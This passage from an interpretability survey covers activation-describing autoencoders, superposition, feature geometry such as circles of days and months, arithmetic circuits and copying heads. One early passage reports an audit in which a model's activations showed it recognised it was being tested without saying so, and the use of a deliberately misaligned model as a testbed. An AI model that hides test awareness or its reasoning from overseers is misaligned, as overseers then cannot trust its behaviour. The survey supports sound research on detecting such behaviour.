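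These results come closer to the psychologists' definition of a concept than a probe or a well-labelled latent does, because one representation supports several different inferences. They support the claim that such representations exist and that Claude uses them, but they don't establish that Claude's other concepts work this way or that the lens finds all of them.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into the activation, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, so the researchers checked it by other methods. While auditing Claude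 Opus 4.6 before its release, they used the descriptions to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They also tried the tool on a deliberately misaligned model, where the right answer was known, and found that AI agents with the tool investigated the model better than agents without it. Adding an artificial flaw to a real model is a useful compromise between a toy case and a natural one.

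Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions for popular open models, so anyone can test whether the descriptions hold up on those models. Outsiders can't repeat the Opus audit without Anthropic's cooperation. To trust its results, they have to assume that a method that works on an open model also works on Opus, which is another inference from smaller models to a larger one.

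Goodfire's claims are easier to test because they concern open models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (each neuron has a positive and a negative one) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. These two figures aren't directly comparable because both the methods and the standard of success have changed.

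IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates the worry with a neuron for pointed objects that might combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The example is silly, but the logic is right, because a correct label for every neuron would still leave out what the neurons do together. Even 100% on Cammarata's measure would therefore not establish completeness.

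Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers have to rely more on reading a model's activations when it writes down less of its reasoning, so the accuracy of these reading methods in frontier models now matters in practice.

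On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the internals of its closed models. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The terms published by Apollo Research, another of the four, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Goodfire's terms are similar, its researchers might be able to report that a feature exists in a frontier model but not publish the activations others would need to check the finding.

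## Superposition and how features are arranged

A language model's activations have at most a few thousand dimensions, but its vocabulary alone has more than fifty thousand tokens, and the model also has to distinguish people, places and ideas. There are far too few dimensions to give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Superposition is the hypothesis that models fit in more features by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes *interference*, where reading an activation along one feature's direction also picks up some of the features that overlap with it.

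Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy model in 2022, where the overlapping directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons. Later work on natural text and larger models has supported superposition much better than it has the regular shapes, and it gives a good explanation of why the shapes did not carry over.

### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each invented feature. The network multiplies the list by a grid of weights $W$ to get a shorter list $h$, then uses the same weights to rebuild the original:

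$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ holds one bias per feature. ReLU, a standard ingredient of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for how important each feature is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, features appeared independently of one another.

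With five features and only two numbers in $h$, what the network stored depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version of the network without ReLU never stored more features than $h$ had numbers.

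The opposed pairs show why ReLU matters. If feature 1 is at +1 on a line and feature 2 is at −1, then $h = x_1 - x_2$. ReLU($h$) recovers feature 1 and ReLU($-h$) recovers feature 2, as long as only one of them is present. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network recovers neither. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for two features in one dimension, the share of their variation that a ReLU decoder misses shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer, while a plain weighted sum always misses at least half.

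In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features in 30 numbers, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others scores 1, and each member of an opposed pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or one half. As the researchers made the features rarer, the scores clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 instead of falling smoothly. These are the values for tetrahedra, triangles, opposed pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted). The researchers compared this to the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere so that they repel one another as little as possible.

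They thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but called the geometry "much more uncertain" and wrote that some of it seemed "too elegant to be true". Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved upper and lower bounds on the loss in similar toy networks, which corroborate some of the original findings. These proofs make the toy networks' behaviour more certain, but they don't show that real networks behave the same way.

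The original evidence for superposition in real networks was indirect. Many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in the image classifier InceptionV1 the proportion of these neurons rises in later layers. The toy model predicts this rise if later layers hold rarer features. But Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can look mixed without any superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. Mixed neurons alone therefore don't show that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

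### A pentagon worked by hand

Five directions of length one, spaced evenly around a circle, are 72° apart. Each overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72°, or 0.31, and with the other two by −0.81. Set every bias to −0.31 so that it cancels the overlap between neighbours. The network then gives these readings:

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
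| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours read 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and ReLU sets the negative readings on the far side to 0. The right feature is the only one with a positive reading, but that reading is below its true strength. Trained pentagons are slightly larger, which corrects for this. If every direction has length 1.2 and every bias is −0.45, a lone feature at full strength reads 0.99 and the others still read 0.

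When features 1 and 3 are both present, the network detects neither. Each lowers the other's reading by 0.81, leaving 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 after the bias, which ReLU sets to zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its output is 0.31 after the bias even though it is absent. The arrangement works only because the features are rare and independent. If each is present 5% of the time, two or more appear together in about 2% of inputs.

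Now suppose that feature 2 always accompanies 1 and 3, as "Christmas" might accompany "December" and "carols". The overlap that did harm when the features were independent now helps. The reading of 0.31, which was false before, now correctly indicates that feature 2 is present. With all three present, the neighbours contribute 0.62 towards feature 2's reading, which rises to 1.31, and features 1 and 3 no longer vanish. The network could even use smaller weights, shortening feature 2's direction to 0.88, and feature 2 would still read about 1 when all three are present, although it would read less well on its own.

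Elhage and colleagues tested simple correlations, using small sets of features that always appeared together. Their networks tended to give these features perpendicular directions. When there wasn't room, the networks placed them side by side, and when space was even tighter, merged them into one. Features in ordinary text are related in far more complicated ways, and it was unclear what shapes those relationships would produce.

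### Words that keep company

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same autoencoder on word data from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out words such as prepositions. Each training example was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network had to compress each of about 1.6 million examples into a list of a few hundred to a thousand numbers. This is a useful step towards closing the gap between synthetic and real data, because the features are known exactly while their correlations come from natural text.

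To see what changes, it helps to split the reading of feature $i$ into parts:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the other features. If features are independent, the sum is noise, and the best arrangement keeps overlaps small or negative. If the features are correlated, the sum carries information about whether feature $i$ is present.

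The network used that information. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words brought the output closer to 1, and "December" was among the most helpful. The effect was more extreme for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, which the network barely registered alone, though it accounted for more than half of their variation in context. ReLU and the bias still suppressed the output for "Beatles" in passages that contained related words but not "Beatles" itself.

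The directions for words clustered by meaning rather than forming pentagons. The sciences shared one region, with separate groups inside it for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they go with. The circle also prevents a mistake when a passage mentions all twelve months, because their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel out.

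Researchers had already seen clusters and circles like these in language models, but the earlier toy model, which had independent features, produced neither. The simplest explanation is that it left out a property of language that determines the shapes. The first of the four assumptions behind any inference from a small task is that the task shares whatever caused the finding. The earlier toy model seems not to have met this assumption, and researchers can identify the missing property.

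However, words can cluster by meaning even when the network represents them poorly. Prieto and colleagues examined the words that the network reconstructed poorly, capturing less than 30% of their variation, and found that these clustered too. The network had placed them in roughly the right region without storing enough to tell whether a particular word was present. So finding "asteroid" among a model's astronomy words doesn't show that the model represents asteroids accurately.

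### How much room the network has

A smaller experiment shows when each arrangement appears. Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months, and trained autoencoders with and without ReLU to compress them into lists of different lengths. The version without ReLU always kept the directions along which the data varied most, and so reproduced the circle. The version with ReLU did the following:

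| Numbers available for 12 features | Arrangement with ReLU |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle, as without ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | Opposed pairs, as in the 2022 toy |
| 12 | Every feature perpendicular to the others |

Both accounts of superposition were therefore right within their own range. The data were the same throughout, and only the amount of room changed.

Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, favours the circle. To filter out interference with ReLU, each feature needs a direction of length about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the network instead relies on the main directions of variation, they add up only to the number of dimensions. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, the totals are about 12 and 4. Weight decay had a similar effect in the text data. Without it, words clustered strongly when the network had 200 dimensions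 and less so at 800, but adding it brought the clusters back at 800. Larger models can still show these effects, which depend on how much room a model has for everything it stores and on how its developers trained it.

Words were also represented differently within one network. In a network with 800 numbers, a plain weighted sum could recover at least half the variation in each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words could be recovered that well only with ReLU, and the remaining 5,400 or so presumably couldn't be. With more room, the months stopped forming a circle and became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still lay in an ordered pattern. A single description of how the model arranges features would therefore be wrong for much of its vocabulary.

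These results come from autoencoders, which reconstruct their input rather than predict the next word. Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week formed a circle. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is much closer to the autoencoder's task than to ordinary language modelling. They can't yet say mathematically when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out.

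### Circles in language models

The circles were first found in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In both models, the reconstruction from one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another showed the months in the same way. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

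Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into simpler parts. Two separate features, each with its own direction, would also fill a plane, so a flat shape alone does not refute the claim that every feature has a single direction. A feature could split into independent parts, as a place splits into latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. Dog breed splits in the second way if each breed has its own direction, since a dog is not both a poodle and a beagle. A circle does not split in either way. Its horizontal position limits its vertical position, so the two are not independent, and both are active for most points.

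They therefore restated the superposition hypothesis. An activation is still a sum of many features in nearly perpendicular parts of the space, but each feature may occupy a plane or a higher-dimensional region instead of a line. In practice, their test gives a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. GPT-2's three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of latents. The search found few other shapes that the researchers could interpret, and they did not know whether the method was missing some or there were few to find.

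Changing a day's place on the circle changed Mistral 7B's and Llama 3 8B's answers to questions about dates. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B seems to add months using ordinary base-ten addition.

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Tuesday" moved Tuesday's position on the circle towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. This suggested that the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate points.

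The main results come from the Llama model. Adding a clock time moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. The model encoded the hour along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. When the researchers pushed Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day in a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the direction that separates late from early, with the part in the plane of the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

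When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the odds became more even. These prompts therefore didn't fill the gaps between days either.

Gupta and colleagues then tested natural text, using about 50,000 excerpts from web pages that each ended in the name of a day. Each day's activations were widely scattered, by 0.65 of the circle's radius, but much of this scatter came from the context. When the researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days, the context moved all seven together. After they subtracted that shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clusters remained. This is good evidence that the arrangement holds on ordinary text as well as on templates, and many claims about features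 are never tested on ordinary text. It is less informative about continuous concepts, such as colour, which the researchers left for later work.

### What the circles do to one direction per concept

The circle counts against the idea that each concept has one direction if the concept is "day of the week", which no single direction can represent. But each day can still have its own direction, with the seven directions overlapping. On a perfectly even circle of radius one, projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values for the other days, so a probe for Monday with a cut-off of 0.8 would make no mistakes.

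The probe could succeed without revealing that the days are arranged in a circle. A researcher who called its direction "the Monday feature" might add it to an activation and be surprised that Sunday and Tuesday also became more likely. Treating the probe's output as the strength of "Monday" would also be misleading, because 0.62 could mean a definite Tuesday or a weak Monday.

Prieto and colleagues argue that the circles don't necessarily refute the linear representation hypothesis, because their autoencoder produced a circle by compressing words that each had a single direction. The seven points that Gupta and colleagues found fit this reading better than a continuous dial would. But Engels and colleagues are right that a researcher who studied the seven directions separately would miss how they fit together. A picture of the circle isn't enough to tell one circular feature from seven overlapping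 ones, because both would look the same.

An autoencoder that makes circles doesn't show that language models make them for the same reason. The best evidence that they do is from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. For word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, they proved that this regularity forces the months into a particular shape. Up to a constant factor, the vector for month number $i$ is

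$$\big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\;\dots\big)$$

The first two entries trace a circle once a year. The later ones trace faster loops, but the circle is the largest part of the shape because $a_1$ is larger than $a_2$ and the rest. The predicted shape closely matched both the activations of a large language model and embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

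They also tried to break the circle by removing every sentence containing two month names, but it survived when the vectors were moderately long. They explain that the time of year also affects many other words, so the order of the months still shows in the words they appear with. The circle is a property of a large part of the vocabulary, which a toy model containing only the twelve months would have missed. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and derives the circle of fifths for the vectors of major and minor chords.

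The same shapes can arise without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another (or in between), on data in which every pair of cities appeared together equally often. The network's vectors for the cities nevertheless contained a map. A linear probe recovered the positions of cities held out from its training, accounting for 98% of the variation. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the map directions in the vectors, and to 22% when they removed those directions. Here the network formed the map because the task needed coordinates. A map or a circle in a frontier model could have either cause, and a researcher would have to examine both the text statistics and how the model uses the shape to tell which.

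### A prediction about width and loss

The geometric shapes found in the 2022 toy model depended on its features being independent. The average overlap between features is a rougher measure, but it depends mostly on geometry, so it is more likely to carry over to large models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used it to predict how fast a language model's loss (its prediction error) falls as its activation vectors gain dimensions.

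They modified the 2022 toy so that some features are more common than others, as words are. With weak superposition, the network stores only the most common features and drops the rest. Its loss then depends on how common the dropped features are. With strong superposition, it stores all of them and the loss comes from interference. For $\nu$ directions of length one in $m$ numbers, the average squared overlap can't fall below

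$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}$$

The average squared overlap between directions is 3/8 for the pentagon. With 50,000 directions, it is about 0.00098 for activations of 1,000 numbers and 0.00048 for 2,000, so doubling the activation length $m$ roughly halves it. The loss depends on squared overlap, so it should fall roughly in proportion to $1/m$. In the toy model, this held for many patterns of feature frequency, as long as the common features were not too dominant.

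To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) that ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the weights that turn the model's last activation into scores for the next token. They then fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the loss that would remain at any size, partly because nobody can predict text perfectly. The toy predicts an exponent $\alpha$ of 1 under strong superposition. The fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. The squared overlaps also fell roughly as $1/m$.

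The toy model could have failed this test, because token frequency in text is inversely proportional to rank, and weak superposition predicts a much slower decline in loss for that pattern. The test also covers real models of widely varying sizes trained on ordinary text, so it bears on both gaps. However, both exponents are below 1 by more than their margins of error. The formula also allows a separate remaining loss for each model family and test dataset, which makes a good fit easier to get.

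Random directions in $m$ dimensions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the measured overlaps can't distinguish a careful arrangement from a haphazard one. They support the claim that large models store more token directions than they have dimensions, but they don't show whether "January" is next to "February". They also cover only tokens at the model's output, not concepts such as dogs or deception in its middle layers.

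Liu and colleagues did not vary the amount of superposition in a language model to see whether the loss changed. They did so in a toy model, where they controlled superposition with weight decay and found that more weight decay led to less superposition. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay encouraged the kind of superposition they studied, but the two results are compatible. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, features are independent and overlap has no benefit, so weight decay makes the network drop the rarer features. When words are correlated, the network can use smaller weights by letting related words overlap. Since language has correlations and developers commonly use weight decay, a toy model without correlations is a poor guide to what weight decay does in a language model.

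The other limit is that the toy model has no layers between storing a feature and reading it back, whereas language models grow in depth as well as width. Liu and colleagues suggest that in the models they tested, the loss from limited depth shrinks at a similar rate to the loss from limited width, which would leave the overall exponent near 1, but they did not measure this. Between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, developers have mostly added layers, so Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more in that range and a prediction based on width to account for less of the improvement.

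## Algorithms and circuits, from synthetic tasks to ordinary text

Language models arrange their features for days and months in circles, but finding a circle doesn't show what the model computes with it. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole computation in one toy network, which adds numbers by turning them into angles. Several teams have since looked for the same procedure in language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Other teams have tested whether circuits for copying words and completing template sentences still work when the text or the model changes.

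### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, they run from 0 to 6, so 5 + 4 gives 2. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

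By then the network was treating each number $a$ as an angle $w_k a$. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, $P$ is the modulus, and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network computes an answer in three steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of the angles for $a$ and $b$.
2. Its attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the angle for $a+b$.
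3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and $a+b$, and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$, step 2 relies on a standard identity, with a similar one for the sine:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The number 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 has −0.90 and −0.43. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum, and its counterpart gives 0.97 for the sine. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. The candidates then score as follows:

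| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

At frequency 1, the right answer scores highest, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 at frequency 1, against 1 for the right answer, so a network that used only that frequency would make mistakes whenever its calculations were slightly off. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

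Few explanations of a neural network have passed as many tests as this one. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with that sum lowered the loss on unseen addition problems. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

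However, not every network that learns modular addition uses this algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Simple networks without attention also used far more frequencies than transformers did, roughly half as many as there are numbers in the task.

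How tidy a network's algorithm looks can depend on the researcher's tools. Networks also learn modular multiplication, but earlier analyses found that they used all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the analysis, which used sines and cosines suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so you can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents, which wrap around at 6. Since 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴, the exponents for 5 × 4 add up to 9, which wraps around to 3, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7, the right answer. When the researchers described the numbers by their exponents, the network's weights looked as tidy as those for addition. In a language model, where nobody knows the right description in advance, a messy result could also come from the method.

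### Addition in language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and a language model has to learn it from whatever sums turn up in its training text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on all sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98%. They found that they could approximate each model's activation for a number $a$ by

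$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big]^\top, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

where $C$ is a grid of fitted weights. The first entry spreads the numbers along a line, and each value of $T$ wraps them around a circle once every $T$ numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

In the sum 36 + 59, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324° on the circle with period 10, where each number is 36° further round than the last. The angles add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting one full turn, which is the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is only 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on this circle that it mostly indicates size, while the circles with shorter periods determine the last digit.

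To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave them a sum such as 12 + 59, replaced the activation for 12 with the helix's approximation of the activation for 36, and measured how much the score for 95 rose. In GPT-J the approximation raised the score by 7.21 on average, against 8.34 for the real activation. A summary using the nine directions along which the activations varied most, the same number of terms as in the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. The helix was less useful for some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5 it did worse than the nine-direction summary (5.16 against 6.65), so the model probably stores more about a number than the helix captures.

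In GPT-J, a small group of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the next token. This matches the toy algorithm's three steps, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines in the second step, though they expect it to be there. They note that Nanda and colleagues never isolated the exact mechanism in the toy network either, although the products were clearly visible in its neurons' activity. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the answer helix had less influence on the output than in the other two.

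*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters a few months earlier, and its conclusion sounds incompatible with the helix. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer (roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough to do arithmetic, and most responded to simple patterns. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but their small contributions together give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern.

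Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern from about 95% by an average of 29 points, and lowered it less on other sums. The researchers could also predict from the numbers in a sum which neurons would matter for it. Removing those neurons hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons tied to patterns the sum didn't fit. The list of patterns is weaker evidence, because the researchers drew it up by eye and acknowledge that it may reflect human habits of description.

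The two accounts partly overlap, despite their titles. A neuron that reads the period-10 part of the answer helix would be active on every sum ending in a certain digit, and a researcher looking for heuristics would reasonably label it "answer ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons whose activity rises and falls periodically with each number and with their sum. The accounts differ on how the model combines these signals. If it adds angles, a single procedure covers every sum, whereas if it relies on separate rules, its accuracy on a given sum depends on how well the rules cover it. GPT-J's errors on about a fifth of the sums don't settle the question, because they could come from incomplete rules or from a noisy version of the single procedure.

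Training does look different in the two settings. The toy network memorised its examples, gradually built the circular algorithm alongside them, and then lost the memorised part to weight decay. Nikankin and colleagues checked Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, the earliest point at which it was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The heuristics were already the main mechanism at the start. On average across the earlier checkpoints, those that survived to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different mechanism. This difference bears on whether whatever caused the finding in the small task is also present when a model learns from ordinary text. The toy network was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times under strong weight decay, which is very different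 from how sums occur in web pages.

A larger commercial model also seems to split addition into parts. Anthropic's public tour of findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, describes two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the answer, the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. The longer report in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes similar parallel paths for spelling. When asked to join the first letters of several words, Claude used separate paths that each promoted one letter, and nothing inside the model represented the finished word until Claude had written it. A major limitation of the tracing method is that it doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

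The toy network's periodic number features carried over to pretrained models, which represent numbers with sines and cosines and use them to add. The language models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, presumably because people write numbers in base ten, whereas the toy network's five frequencies have no such meaning. It is much less certain that the rest of the algorithm carried over, because nobody has observed a pretrained model multiplying the sines and cosines. The toy task also could not have revealed how a model estimates the size of a sum, since modular addition discards the size. A model may also have a circular representation without using it to add, as Llama-3.1-8B's base-ten addition of months suggests.

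### Copying heads

Findings about copying have generalised from synthetic tasks to ordinary text better than findings about arithmetic. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and, some pages later, repeats the word "Ada". In an early layer, a *previous-token head* adds to the representation of "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came just before it. At the second "Ada", an *induction head* in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Lovelace" and make it a likelier next word. The same mechanism works on sequences of random tokens, so researchers can study it where only copying would help predict the next token.

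*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used 2,000 such sequences. Each contained a random pair of tokens, A and B, somewhere in the middle and ended with A, so the right continuation was B. In three models trained on ordinary text, Xu removed the heads whose attention to B was at least 50 times what an even spread would give, and measured how much performance fell. All three models have about a billion parameters active at a time. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are standard transformers, while OLMoE sends each token through only some of its 64 subnetworks.

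Only three or four heads in each model met the condition. Removing them cut accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25% in Pythia, from 1% to 0.05% in OLMo, and from 4.8% to 0% in OLMoE. Removing the previous-token heads also nearly eliminated copying in all three models, as the two-step mechanism predicts.

These accuracies were low to begin with, and the comparison with random heads was unstable. Removing random heads from the same layers should have little effect, but in OLMoE it cut accuracy to 1.3%, probably because those layers contain other heads that help with copying. In a follow-up check on Pythia with a larger set of heads, one random removal raised accuracy to 36%, while eight others averaged 8%. The Pythia result therefore needs support from more than one random comparison.

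Xu then tested some of the heads on natural text, at positions in web pages where the correct next token had appeared earlier on the page. In OLMoE, removing the four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and it lowered the score of the correct token 13.5 times as much. Removing the copying heads also hurt Pythia 410M on natural text. These results show that researchers can use made-up test inputs to find heads that matter on real text. Because the models had learned from ordinary text, the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on made-up data would have the same heads.

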